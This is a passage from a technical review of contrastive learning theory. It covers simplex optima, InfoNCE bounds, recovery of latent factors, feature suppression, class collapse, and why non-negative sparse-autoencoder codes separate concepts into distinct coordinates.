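$$0\le\Big\|\sum_k v_k\Big\|^2=K+\sum_{k\ne l}v_k\cdot v_l.$$

There are $K(K-1)$ terms in the last sum, so the average cosine between different classes is at least $-1/(K-1)$. The push adds up exponentials of these cosines. Exponentials curve upward, so for a given average their sum is smallest when all the cosines are equal. The best arrangement is therefore the simplex, where every pair of classes has cosine $-1/(K-1)$.

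| Classes | Cosine between classes | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | Opposite points |
| 4 | −1/3 | Corners of a tetrahedron |
| 1,000 | About −0.001 | Nearly right angles |

The simplex only fits if $K\le d+1$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $d$ is the number of dimensions. It can have at most two points on a line, three in a plane and four in ordinary space. ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore cannot form a simplex in a 128-dimensional output. For most cases where $K>d+1$, mathematicians do not know the best arrangement.

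Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved the full result for the outside form of the supervised loss. If the classes are equally large, $K\le d+1$ and the encoder can place points anywhere, the loss reaches its minimum if and only if all members of each class sit on the same point and the class points form a simplex. This removes all variation within a class, a loss of information that the next section discusses. The proof has to account for batches with different best arrangements. For example, the best arrangement for five dogs, three cats and a bus differs from the best for three of each. Graf and colleagues group the terms by how many members of a class each batch contains, then use the equal class sizes to show that the simplex minimises the sum over all batches.

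The least possible loss for an anchor, in a batch of $b$ examples of which $l$ belong to its class, is

$$\log\Big[(l-1)+(b-l)\,e^{-\frac{K}{(K-1)\tau}}\Big].$$

This formula also shows that the loss depends little on the exact angles between class centres. With ten classes, τ=0.1, and a batch of 256 that includes 26 members of the anchor's class, moving the class centres from right angles to the full simplex lowers the loss per anchor by about 0.0003, out of a total of 3.2.

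So a loss close to its minimum is weak evidence of a simplex, and Graf and colleagues' own experiment illustrates the problem. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with these settings and got within 0.03% of the theoretical minimum. The class centres were still clearly less separated than in a simplex. Graf and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU at the end of the network, which makes every coordinate non-negative, so that no two centres can be more than a right angle apart. The simplex needs a cosine of −1/9. On CIFAR-100 the target is −1/99, and there the shortfall was too small to notice. (Non-negative codes have a different optimum, which a later section derives.)

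Two further points limit what we can infer about features from a simplex. Graf and colleagues prove that cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, has the same optimal arrangement when the lengths of the representations are bounded, so the simplex is not specific to contrastive training. The theorem also applies to any equally sized groups, so if the labels were shuffled at random, the optimum would still be a simplex, with dogs and lorries mixed at every corner.

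Random labels are harder for real networks to fit. As Graf and colleagues flipped more of the training labels, the time contrastive training needed to fit them grew faster than linearly, and on CIFAR-10 contrastive training no longer fitted all of them beyond 80% corruption. With cross-entropy, the time grew roughly linearly. The theorem does not capture this difficulty because its encoder fits every labelling equally well.

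### Why training without labels comes close to a supervised loss

Training without labels lets false negatives into the loss. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, asked how much they matter. They used a slight variant of InfoNCE that leaves the positive out of the denominator, and compared it with a supervised version that also leaves out the false negatives. In both, the only positives are altered versions of the same image. For $C$ equally large classes they prove

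$$\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}\;\le\;\mathcal L_{\text{self}}\;\le\;\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}+\log\Big(1+\frac{e^2}{C-1}\Big).$$

At τ=1, one term in the denominator can be at most $e^2$ times as large as another. There are about $C-1$ times as many different-class terms as same-class ones, so adding the same-class terms multiplies the denominator by at most $1+e^2/(C-1)$. This raises the loss by at most the logarithm of that factor, which is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. At lower temperatures, $e^{2/\tau}$ from the previous section replaces $e^2$ and grows rapidly as τ falls.

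The simplex minimises the supervised version of the loss when the classes are equal in size and there are enough dimensions. Nothing pulls two different dogs together, but the loss pushes every dog away from the same other classes. When those classes sit on the other corners of a simplex, the one remaining corner is the best place for all the dogs.

In the experiments, Luthra and colleagues trained a large ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, mini-ImageNet (100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The gap between the two losses stayed within the bound and shrank as they trained on more classes. Networks trained without labels also reached nearly as low a supervised loss as networks trained on that loss directly. Their accuracy was another matter. With 100 labelled examples per class, linear classifiers on the two kinds of representation scored as follows:

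| Dataset | Trained without labels | Same-class negatives left out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| mini-ImageNet | 72.9% | 81.3% |

The bound is much tighter for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, yet the accuracy gap is larger. Two losses can have similar values without having similar minimisers, as Luthra and colleagues acknowledge. (The paired runs of Luthra and colleagues, described in the previous section, were a follow-up on this question. They compared the tables of similarities between examples, because the two networks' weights were a poor guide.)

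The bound also holds for every division of the data into $C$ equal groups, including random ones, so it cannot explain why the groups that emerge are dogs and lorries. The altered versions must be part of the explanation. *Understanding InfoNCE* derives a target for the softmax probability of each pair of views, which is higher for views that often arise from the same source. In a synthetic test with three categories, the largest predicted probability was 0.00122 and the measured one was 0.00115. If crops of different dogs overlap more than crops of dogs and lorries do, these targets would help explain why dogs cluster together.

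Luthra and colleagues also found that self-supervised training only modestly reduced the spread of each class relative to the distance between class centres. But it reduced the spread along the line joining two centres, which is what makes a linear classifier confuse the two classes, by about a factor of ten. This helps to explain how classes can be separable without being tight, as in Wang and Liu's experiments. The accompanying error bound is loose. With 500 labels per class, it guarantees an error below 45% on two-class tasks, where guessing gives 50%.

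### What a Gaussian representation tells us

A uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere looks nearly Gaussian along any single direction. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, used this kind of approximation to get a loss they could solve. They let the representation $y$ vary in length, with an average squared length of 1 around its mean. If $y$ is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ and the batch is infinitely large, InfoNCE equals, up to a constant,

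$$t\,\mathbb E\|y-y^+\|^2-\tfrac12\log\det(\Sigma+\epsilon I)-\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\!\big[\Sigma(\Sigma+\epsilon I)^{-1}\big],\qquad \epsilon=\tfrac{1}{2t},$$

where $t$ is an inverse temperature. The distance term is alignment again. The determinant measures the volume of the cloud of points, and the trace term favours the same arrangements. For a fixed total variance, the volume is largest when all directions have the same variance. With two directions, an even split gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09. So the uniformity part is lowest when the representation is whitened, with equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

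When the alterations disturb some directions more than others, full whitening reduces alignment too much. Torralba and Weiss find the optimum for a network in which only the last layer can change. They use "waterfilling", which distributes a fixed total variance in small steps, each time to the direction where it lowers the loss most. Directions that the alterations disturb heavily usually get no variance, so the best representation uses only some of the available dimensions.

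For simple alterations such as shifts, blurring and changes of brightness, Torralba and Weiss could write down the best representation exactly. It measures how strongly certain spatial frequencies occur in the image. Any large enough set of frequencies below the blur's cut-off works equally well, as does any rotation of the result. They see no reason to expect such a representation to be especially useful for recognition. With noisier alterations, the choice of frequencies matters. Small one-layer networks trained on six synthetic and three real datasets learned wave-shaped filters, as predicted, but the filters became more localised with the elaborate alterations that practitioners use. The networks were far from state-of-the-art, and a simple linear whitening of the pixels could match most of their gain over random weights on CIFAR-10.

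The log-determinant loss also depends on the spread of the points only through their covariance, and covariance alone can't establish that the points are uniform. The four corners of a square have the same mean and covariance as the full circle, but InfoNCE's uniformity term is 0.868 for the square and 0.824 for the circle. The two losses agree only when the points are Gaussian.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Gaussianization*, studied what such tests certify. With unlimited negatives, they split the amount by which InfoNCE exceeds its minimum into two parts:

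$$\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*=\frac{1-\mathbb E[u\cdot u^+]}{\tau}+\mathcal U,$$

where $\mathcal U$ is zero only for the uniform distribution. A test that matches means and covariances cannot bound $\mathcal U$. VICReg, which penalises only these statistics, aligned positive pairs well in their experiments (average cosine 0.98) but had $\mathcal U=1.38$, against 0.02 for InfoNCE. They had tuned VICReg only lightly, but theory predicts a gap of this kind.

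Wang and Isola's uniformity measure, which averages $e^{-\gamma\|u-u'\|^2}$ over pairs, usually with γ=2, works better with a sharper kernel (larger γ). Zhao and colleagues prove that the measure keeps $\mathcal U$ in proportion only if $\gamma\ge 1/(2\tau)$, because a blunter kernel is barely sensitive to fine clumps. At τ=0.2 the threshold is 2.5. Networks trained with γ=2.5 ended with $\mathcal U=0.022$, about the same as with InfoNCE, while those trained with γ=1 ended with 0.18.

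Even a perfectly uniform and perfectly aligned representation may fail to distinguish inputs. Suppose each input's content is an angle on a circle, both members of a positive pair share that angle, and the encoder doubles it. The outputs are uniform and every positive pair coincides, so the limiting loss is at its minimum. But opposite angles have the same representation, so no classifier can tell them apart.

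### From the optimum to a trained network

Losses with the same minimisers can lead training to different representations. Zhao and colleagues built a loss with exactly the same minimisers as InfoNCE. It averages the two vectors of each positive pair, scales the result by a random length, and tests whether the outcome is Gaussian. If the vectors disagree, their average is shorter, so one test detects both misalignment and unevenness. They trained networks on synthetic inputs that combined shared content with a "style" that differed between the two views. A probe explained 11% of the variance in style after training on this loss and none after InfoNCE. Away from the optimum, keeping a little style smooths out an uneven distribution, which lowers the loss more than the disagreement between the vectors raises it.

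An explicit penalty on misalignment removed the style, but training still did not minimise the loss. Networks trained on the penalised loss reached 0.0036, while networks trained with InfoNCE scored 0.0017 on that same loss, so a better solution existed that the optimiser did not find.

Calder and Lee (2025), in *Dynamics Over Landscape*, argue against relying on the loss alone. Once an encoder maps all altered versions of an image to one point, the loss depends only on where the points lie, not on which images lie there. If a photo collection is sorted into four random piles of equal size and each pile is sent to one corner of a square, the gradient of the loss is zero by their theorem, even though the piles mean nothing. Calder and Lee call such arrangements local minimisers, but their calculation moves each pile as a unit. Spreading the members of a pile apart would still lower the loss,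 so it is safer to call these arrangements stationary points.

Calder and Lee's alternative explanation is that all images share the network's weights, so an update for one image also moves the others, and tends to move some much more than others. They prove that once this coupling is sufficiently stronger within clusters than between them, the clusters become linearly separable in finite time. The proof assumes a particular structure in the alterations, which must connect related examples without scattering them too far. They did not prove that training has to make the coupling this uneven, but in experiments on synthetic shapes, images, text and solutions of differential equations, their measure of the coupling rose sharply before the clusters separated.

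## Which features does contrastive training keep, and which does it lose?

A photograph of a dog depends on many factors, such as the breed, the pose and the colour of the light. An encoder can record some of these, ignore the others and still spread its points evenly over the sphere. Which factors it records depends mostly on how much each one varies within positive pairs, and partly on the network and the training algorithm.

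### When training recovers every factor

The most favourable result comes from Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. They assume that a list of hidden factors $z$ generates each input $x=g(z)$, and that $g$ never maps two different lists to the same input. The lists have unit length and cover a sphere evenly. The positive $\tilde z$ of an anchor $z$ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere:

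$$p(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z}.$$

Positives cluster around the anchor, and $\kappa$ sets how tightly, but any point on the sphere can be drawn as a positive. Under these conditions, every encoder that minimises InfoNCE with infinitely many negatives recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection.

The proof concerns the combined map $h(z)=f(g(z))$, which takes the true factors to the output of the encoder $f$. It has three steps:

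1. With unlimited negatives, the loss equals (up to a constant) the cross-entropy between $p$ and the distribution that the encoder implies, $q_h(\tilde z\mid z)\propto e^{h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)/\tau}$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal.
2. If they are equal, their exponents must match, which gives $h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)=z\cdot\tilde z$ when $\kappa=1/\tau$. For other values of $\kappa$, the network has to be able to rescale its outputs.
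3. A map that preserves dot products on a sphere also preserves distances, so it can only be a rotation or reflection.

*A Probabilistic Generalization of the Mazur-Ulam Theorem* (Zaliaduonis and Gatidis, 2026) gives a short proof of the last step, similar to locating a phone from its distances to several masts. The proof starts with $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions that don't all lie in one hyperplane. Exactly one rigid motion carries these points to their images, and the distances to them determine where every other point goes. The argument only needs distances to be preserved for almost all pairs of points. Zaliaduonis and colleagues used it to re-prove the recovery theorem without the original requirement that $h$ be differentiable.

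Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem on ten artificial factors, using a random neural network to generate data from them. When the assumptions held, a linear regression on the encoder's outputs explained 99.4% of the variance in the factors. It still explained at least 98% when they used other distributions for the anchors and positives, while a regression on the raw inputs explained only 62% to 68%. The encoder failed to recover the factors once the data as a whole were more tightly concentrated than the positives around an anchor, because positives then looked just like negatives.

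### What the rotation means for interpretability

Suppose the two factors of an object are its size and its brightness, with values (0.6, 0.8). One encoder outputs these values, and another rotates them by 45 degrees, giving (−0.14, 0.99). Both encoders have the same loss. In the second, one coordinate measures the sum of size and brightness, and the other measures their difference. A linear probe trained on labels can undo the rotation, so the classes remain as separable as before, but no single coordinate corresponds to size.

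Zaliaduonis and colleagues measured both properties on a sphere in three dimensions. Their encoders reproduced the dot products between points with an average error of 0.007 to 0.031. When they matched each output coordinate to a different factor as well as possible, the average correlation was only 0.78 to 0.86. Even these correlations overstate the agreement, because a random rotation in three dimensions also produces fairly high ones.

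The ambiguity comes from the dot product, and a different measure of similarity can remove it. Zimmermann and colleagues prove this for factors that fill a bounded convex region, such as a box. If the loss compares points by, say, the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, and the positives vary in the matching way, then every minimiser recovers the individual factors up to their order, sign and scale. In an experiment of this kind, the average correlation was 98.6%. It fell to between 44% and 60% when the outputs were unbounded and either the loss or the variation in the positives was rotationally symmetric. Confining the outputs to a box gave over 99% even with a rotationally symmetric loss, probably because a box has axes of its own. (Non-negative codes remove the rotation in a similar way, as the next section explains.)

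### A factor that never varies within a pair

Real positives don't vary in every factor. Cropping and recolouring change a photograph's framing and colours, but a photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Such positives fail the diversity condition defined by Zaliaduonis and colleagues, which requires that, for almost every anchor, any region of factor values with non-zero probability in the data also has non-zero probability among that anchor's positives.

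The condition fails if, for example, the factors are positions on a globe and a positive always has the same latitude as its anchor. All the positives of an anchor then lie on one circle, which has no area, so almost the whole globe is out of reach. The second step of the proof then doesn't constrain the dot products between points at different latitudes.

There is a worse problem, which is that faithful maps no longer minimise the loss. Write $z=(u,v)$, where $u$ stays fixed within a pair and $v$ varies, and consider an encoder that shrinks the varying part:

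$$h_\lambda(u,v)=\frac{(u,\lambda v)}{\|(u,\lambda v)\|},\qquad \lambda<1.$$

If an anchor has $\|u\|=0.6$ and $\|v\|=0.8$, and its positive has a $v$ pointing 60 degrees away from the anchor's, the cosine between anchor and positive is 0.68 in the faithful map, 0.70 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.85 at $\lambda=0.5$. Shrinking $v$ also makes the points less uniform, but near the faithful map the drop in uniformity grows only with the square of the distortion, while the gain in alignment grows in proportion to it. A small enough distortion therefore always lowers the loss.

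In the experiments, five generators turned points on the sphere into inputs. The table gives the $R^2$ of a linear regression between the true factors and the encoder's outputs, where 1 means perfect recovery. The "matched encoder" has an architecture that mirrors the generator, while the other columns use a general-purpose network.

| Generator | All factors vary | One factor fixed | One fixed, corrected loss | One fixed, matched encoder |
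|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | – |
| Rotated patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

With ten factors, fixing just one reduced $R^2$ from at least 0.97 to about 0.02. Poor optimisation did not cause this drop. For the identity generator, the general-purpose network reached a lower loss with a distorted map (5.71) than the matched encoder did with a nearly faithful one (6.06).

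$R^2$ measures only linear recovery, so a low value does not prove that the information is gone. An earlier theorem (von Kügelgen et al., 2021) shows that contrastive training can isolate the factors that stay constant within pairs, but only as a block. The encoder may still mix these factors nonlinearly within the block, so the theorem does not guarantee that any one of them has its own direction.

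The corrected loss takes its negatives from the same circle as the anchor. In practice, these are other altered versions of the anchor. Faithful maps then minimise this loss, but so do many unfaithful ones. For example, turning each circle of latitude on the globe by a different amount would break up the continents but leave the dot products within each circle, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Even matched encoders recovered the factors poorly when all the negatives came from the anchor's circle, with $R^2$ between 0.57 and 0.71.

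Zaliaduonis and colleagues also trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with three networks of about 11 million weights each: a convolutional ResNet-18, a vision transformer, and a plain network that treats an image as an unstructured list of numbers. They trained each network five times with all the alterations, five times with cropping alone, and five times with everything except cropping. Judged by a linear classifier, the ResNet-18 did best and the plain network worst in all three cases. The gap between them was moderate with all the alterations and substantially larger without cropping.

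This fits the idea that a suitable architecture matters more when the pairs vary less, but it only weakly supports the theorem. Nobody knows the true factors of CIFAR-10, so we can't tell from classification accuracy whether an encoder recovered them. Cropping might also matter for some other reason, such as forcing the network to relate different parts of an object.

### When factors vary by different amounts

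Most alterations fall between these two cases. Blurring changes sharpness moderately, and heavy cropping changes position a great deal. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE: Identifying the Gap Between Theory and Practice*, model this by giving each factor its own concentration $\Lambda_i$:

$$p(z^+\mid z)\propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i\Lambda_i\,(z_i^+-z_i)^2\Big).$$

A high $\Lambda_i$ means that factor $i$ hardly changes within a pair. Ordinary InfoNCE tends to lose the factors that change most. A modified loss, AnInfoNCE, replaces the dot product with a weighted distance and learns one weight per output coordinate. Its minimisers provably recover all the factors up to a rotation that can only mix factors with equal $\Lambda_i$. If every factor had a different $\Lambda_i$, each would get its own coordinate, up to sign.

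On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, AnInfoNCE recovered more of the information that InfoNCE discards, but classification accuracy fell. The usual benchmarks test object classification, and standard augmentations don't change an object's class. An encoder that discards blur and position can therefore score well on these benchmarks but be useless for studying blur.

### Feature suppression

An encoder can also lose a feature that stays constant within every positive pair. This is called feature suppression, and it happens when several features could identify the positive but the encoder uses only some of them. Under the strict definition in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021), an encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of its outputs doesn't depend on the feature's value, so no classifier could read the feature from them.

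Suppose the anchor is a photograph of a red cube, the positive is another crop of it, and the negatives are a blue ball and a green cone. An encoder that records only colour or only shape can pick out the positive. If a red ball is added to the negatives, the colour-only encoder gives it the same similarity to the anchor as the positive, so the positive's probability is at most one half and the loss is at least $\log 2\approx 0.69$. Recording shape would lower the loss. If every negative is red, colour doesn't help to pick out the positive, and the encoder gets the lowest loss by using the whole sphere for shape.

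Robinson and colleagues prove general versions of both points. If each feature is evenly distributed over a sphere, then for any feature, some encoders that minimise the loss suppress it and others distinguish it. If the anchor, positive and negatives always have the same value for a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. Harder negatives can therefore make an encoder learn a new feature at the expense of an old one.

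They saw this trade-off in artificial images with ten possible colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Across 33 encoders with different settings, those with lower loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. High temperatures favoured colour, while low temperatures and harder negatives favoured shape and texture and made colour worse. To reduce suppression, they add a second copy of the loss that artificially lowers the positive's similarity and raises each negative's. An easy feature then no longer brings the loss close to zero, and they report that suppression fell without the same trade-off.

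An easy feature can keep a model from learning others because, once that feature identifies the positive, the loss exerts little further pull or push on the embeddings. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) demonstrates this by adding a different watermark to each CIFAR-10 image, shared by both versions of the image. SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero with the watermarks and fell much more slowly without them.

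Widening the encoder can reduce feature suppression. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023), Xue, Joshi and colleagues studied a linear encoder with too few outputs for all the features. Among its many loss-minimising solutions, the one with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most across the data. They also trained image networks on CIFAR-100 pictures with one random bit added in an extra channel. Increasing the network's width from 4 to 128 raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 11.7% to 38.5%. A wider network has more capacity as well as more outputs, so the gain may not come only from the extra outputs. Their theory also includes a case where extra outputs don't help, because data augmentation disturbs the wanted feature and leaves a highly distinctive irrelevant one intact.

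In that case the alterations have to change. Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, analysed inputs made of a few active features plus much stronger random noise. Without alterations, a one-layer network learns the noise, which is unique to each input and so identifies it perfectly. They then masked a random half of the coordinates in one version of an input and the other half in the other version. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it no longer helps the network match the two versions. The active features affect both halves, so the network learned those instead.

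Image networks showed a similar effect. Networks trained with cropping alone kept a mixture of colour features. Adding colour distortion removed much of that mixture, and the networks learned edges and shapes better. This helps with recognising objects but hurts tasks that depend on colour. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), on diagnosing a form of leukaemia, therefore defines suppression relative to a chosen family of features. Suppression occurs if the representation misses at least one feature in the family.

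### Class collapse

When labels define the positive pairs, training pushes the network to discard differences within a class. If every dog is a positive for every other dog, the loss pulls poodles and terriers together, and at the simplex optimum all dogs map to one point. This is called class collapse. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Perfectly Balanced* that, given enough data, a simple classifier on top of an encoder that collapses its training classes will fail to separate subclasses by any substantial margin.

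Xue and colleagues prove that an encoder that collapses its training images need not collapse new ones. In their linear model, the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, so the training data leave many directions of the input space unused. Weights along those directions have no effect on the training outputs, but they can still carry subclass information about new inputs. Some minimisers of the supervised loss therefore separate the subclasses of new examples almost perfectly. The minimiser with the smallest weights puts no weight on those directions, so it collapses new examples too.

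Gradient descent seems to pass through a solution that separates the subclasses before ending up near the collapsed one. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 using only its 20 broad categories as labels, and tested how well a linear classifier could distinguish the 100 subclasses. Accuracy on the subclasses rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then fell, while accuracy on the broad categories never dropped. They conjecture that gradient descent unlearns the subclasses because it is biased toward simple solutions, but they haven't proved it for this loss. Their theorems also use a squared penalty on similarities instead of the softmax.

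One remedy is to mix the supervised loss with the self-supervised one, which uses no labels. In the same CIFAR-100 setting, a mixture with 80% of the weight on the supervised loss raised accuracy on the finer classes from 26.1% to 41.4%.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out how much variation such a mixture preserves. Their loss is

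$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{sup}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{self}}.$$

The best arrangement is a simplex with one corner per class at $\alpha=0$ and one corner per image at $\alpha=1$. Every optimum in between provably belongs to a single family connecting these two arrangements, provided the space has nearly as many dimensions as there are images. Throughout this family, the variance within classes and the variance between classes add up to 1.

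For $K$ classes with many images each, the optimum avoids collapse when

$$\alpha>\frac{K}{K-1+\exp\!\big(\tfrac{K}{(K-1)\tau}\big)}.$$

With ten classes, the threshold is 0.80 at τ=0.9, 0.55 at τ=0.5 and about 0.00015 at τ=0.1. As a class collapses, each point's nearest neighbors are members of its own class, so a low temperature pushes them apart. If the two losses have equal weight, preventing collapse requires a temperature below about 0.46 for ten classes and 0.14 for 1,000.

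The within-class variances that Lee, Oh and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 agreed well with this theory, even though their 128-dimensional outputs were too small for the theorem to apply strictly. They also trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at τ=0.1 and tested it on 11 other classification datasets:

| α | Variance within classes | Average accuracy on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.014 | 68.0% |
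| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.830 | 63.1% |

A moderate amount of variance worked best, but the nearly collapsed network scored only about one point lower. This may be because variance was measured at the output of the projector, a small extra network that was removed before testing. The layers beneath it may have kept differences that the projector erased.

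Variance within a class is also not enough to make its subclasses discriminable. If the dogs occupy a hundred points around their corner of the simplex and swap places at random, the variance stays the same, but poodles and terriers are mixed together. Chen, Fu and colleagues show that a supervised loss with an added term for spreading out each class can have the same value before and after such swaps. They compare two spread-out arrangements whose accuracy on subclasses differs by 35.4 percentage points.

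Keeping images of similar dogs together requires something besides the spreading term. Chen, Fu and colleagues used altered versions of each image and an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the images of each class, which requires it to encode how they differ. Together with the spreading term, these methods improved subclass accuracy on five datasets by an average of 11.1 points over supervised contrastive training.

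### What the choice of pairs decides

A distinction is discriminable after training only if the training pairs made it useful for finding the positive, or if the encoder preserved it for another reason, such as its architecture or a reconstruction loss. Even a useful feature may be lost if an easier one is enough to identify the positive. The negatives matter as much as the positives. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), which studies models trained on pairs of sounds and descriptions, argues that the make-up of a batch determines which attribute the model learns, not just how quickly it learns.

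This lets us predict some blind spots before any probing. When Zehavi and colleagues pair tokens from texts about the same author, the contrastive term rewards the network for separating one author from another, but not for separating an author's birthplace from the same author's profession, which it discourages by pulling those tokens together.

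## Why do non-negative codes turn separated examples into separate coordinates?

A sparse autoencoder's encoder ends in a ReLU, so its codes contain no negative numbers. This changes which arrangement of points minimises a contrastive loss. With ordinary representations, the loss determines the angles between points but leaves the coordinate axes arbitrary. The axes do matter when the codes are non-negative, and in the best arrangement an anchor shares no active coordinates with its negatives.

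### A right angle is the best a push can do

The dot product of two vectors adds up the products of their matching coordinates:

$$u\cdot v=\sum_q u_q v_q.$$

If no coordinate is negative, no term in the dot product is negative, so the cosine cannot fall below 0. It reaches 0 only if every term is 0, which means that in each coordinate at least one of the two vectors is 0. A vector's support is the set of its nonzero coordinates, so two such vectors have disjoint supports.

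If codes can contain negative numbers, two codes can be at right angles without using separate coordinates, because the terms in their dot product can cancel. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) are at right angles, although both use both coordinates.

Two classes can be represented as two arrows in a plane. Without restrictions, contrastive training turns the arrows until they point in opposite directions, along any line through the origin. If both coordinates must be non-negative, the arrows have to stay in the upper-right quarter of the plane, where the widest possible angle between them is a right angle. They form that angle only when one arrow lies along each axis, though either class can take either axis.

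| | Any sign allowed | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine at the optimum, 2 classes | −1 | 0 |
| Cosine at the optimum, K classes | −1/(K−1) | 0 |
| Dimensions needed for K classes | K−1 | K |
| Can the optimum be rotated freely? | Yes | No |

The two optima are closely related. If each of K classes has its own coordinate, subtracting the average of the K class vectors from each one produces a simplex. Non-negativity requires one extra dimension and raises the minimum loss, but it also forces the class vectors to lie along the coordinate axes.

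### The lower bound on the loss

Zehavi and colleagues turn this observation into a bound on InfoNCE. Their contrastive SAE, SCALPEL (described in the next section), uses the inside form of the loss. Before comparing codes, they multiply each latent by the length of its decoder vector, for the same reason as in the sparsity penalty.

For an anchor with $p$ positives and $n$ negatives, let $A^+$ be the sum of $e^{s/\tau}$ over the positives, where $s$ is the cosine with the anchor, and let $A^-$ be the same sum over the negatives. The loss is

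$$\ell=-\log\frac{A^+}{A^++A^-}=\log\Big(1+\frac{A^-}{A^+}\Big).$$

Every cosine lies between 0 and 1. A positive therefore adds at most $e^{1/\tau}$ to $A^+$, and a negative adds at least $e^0=1$ to $A^-$. Putting the two limits together gives

$$\ell\ \ge\ \log\Big(1+\frac np\,e^{-1/\tau}\Big).$$

Equality holds exactly when every positive has cosine 1 with the anchor and every negative has cosine 0. Each positive's code is then a positive multiple of the anchor's, and no negative shares an active latent with the anchor.

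With 100 negatives and 10 positives, the lower bound on the loss is about 0.0005 at τ=0.1 and 1.54 at τ=1. If the negatives could point the opposite way, the minimum at τ=1 would be 0.86. So a loss of 1.54 is the best possible at τ=1, while a loss of 0.01 at τ=0.1 is about twenty times the minimum.

What if training only comes close? Write $R=A^-/A^+$ and let $R^*=\tfrac np e^{-1/\tau}$ be its smallest possible value. Suppose $R\le(1+\delta)R^*$. The ratio splits into two factors,

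$$\frac{R}{R^*}=\frac{A^-}{n}\cdot\frac{p\,e^{1/\tau}}{A^+},$$

and neither can be smaller than 1, so neither can exceed $1+\delta$. For the negatives, this means that the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ is at most $1+\delta$. Since $e^x\ge 1+x$, their average cosine is at most $\tau\delta$. For the positives, a similar argument compares an exponential curve with the straight line between its endpoints, and shows that their average cosine falls short of 1 by at most

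$$\frac{\delta}{(1+\delta)(1-e^{-1/\tau})}.$$

At τ=0.1 and δ=0.5, the negatives have an average cosine of at most 0.05 and the positives an average of at least 0.67. This guarantee applies only if the loss is below about 0.0007. At a loss of 0.01, δ is about 21, and the limit $\tau\delta$ on the negatives' average cosine is above 1, so every cosine satisfies it. The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, which gives a tighter limit of $\tau\log(1+\delta)$, or 0.31 at the same loss.

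The limit for the positives leaves less room for improvement, and the weakness is in the loss itself. Suppose one of the ten positives matches the anchor exactly and the other nine share no latents with it. At τ=0.1 the loss is still only 0.0045, because the single match supplies almost all of $A^+$. The inside form can therefore be close to its minimum even when a concept's examples have split into small groups.

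### What the bound leaves open

Concepts with disjoint supports can still use several latents each. If dogs have the code (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and cars have (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), the contrastive term is already at its minimum. It separates blocks of latents, regardless of how many latents each block contains. Zehavi and colleagues rely on the sparsity penalty to shrink the blocks. They prove that in a code of length 1 whose entries sum to $a$, the $K$ largest entries hold at least $1-a^2/K$ of the squared length. If the entries sum to 2, for example, the eight largest hold at least half. Reconstruction rules out the all-zero code, because an SAE whose code is always zero can at best output the average activation for every input.

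But reconstruction can also work against separation, and the argument assumes that it doesn't. Text about one author shares grammar, punctuation and common words with text about anything else, and an SAE has to represent this shared material to rebuild the activations. With strictly disjoint supports, it would need one set of latents for English in passages about the author and another for English everywhere else. Zehavi and colleagues explicitly assume that the separated code reconstructs about as well as the alternatives, with a similar sparsity penalty.

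The theorem also covers only pairs declared negative. SCALPEL contrasts each target author with background text, not with the other authors, so two authors can share latents without penalty. The selection procedure did pick the same latents for several authors, and Zehavi and colleagues warn that removing a shared latent for one author could affect another.

Finally, the proof describes the minimum but doesn't show that training finds it. The ReLU is a particular obstacle because it passes back no gradient when its output is 0. If the codes of two positives have no active latent in common, moving them together would require switching on a latent that is off in one of them. The ReLU blocks that signal, so the pull between the two codes is exactly zero. Updates from other examples can still bring them together, since all examples share the encoder's weights. In practice, SCALPEL's codes reached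 a separation gap of 0.43, whereas the ideal geometry would give 1.

### How non-negativity removes the rotation

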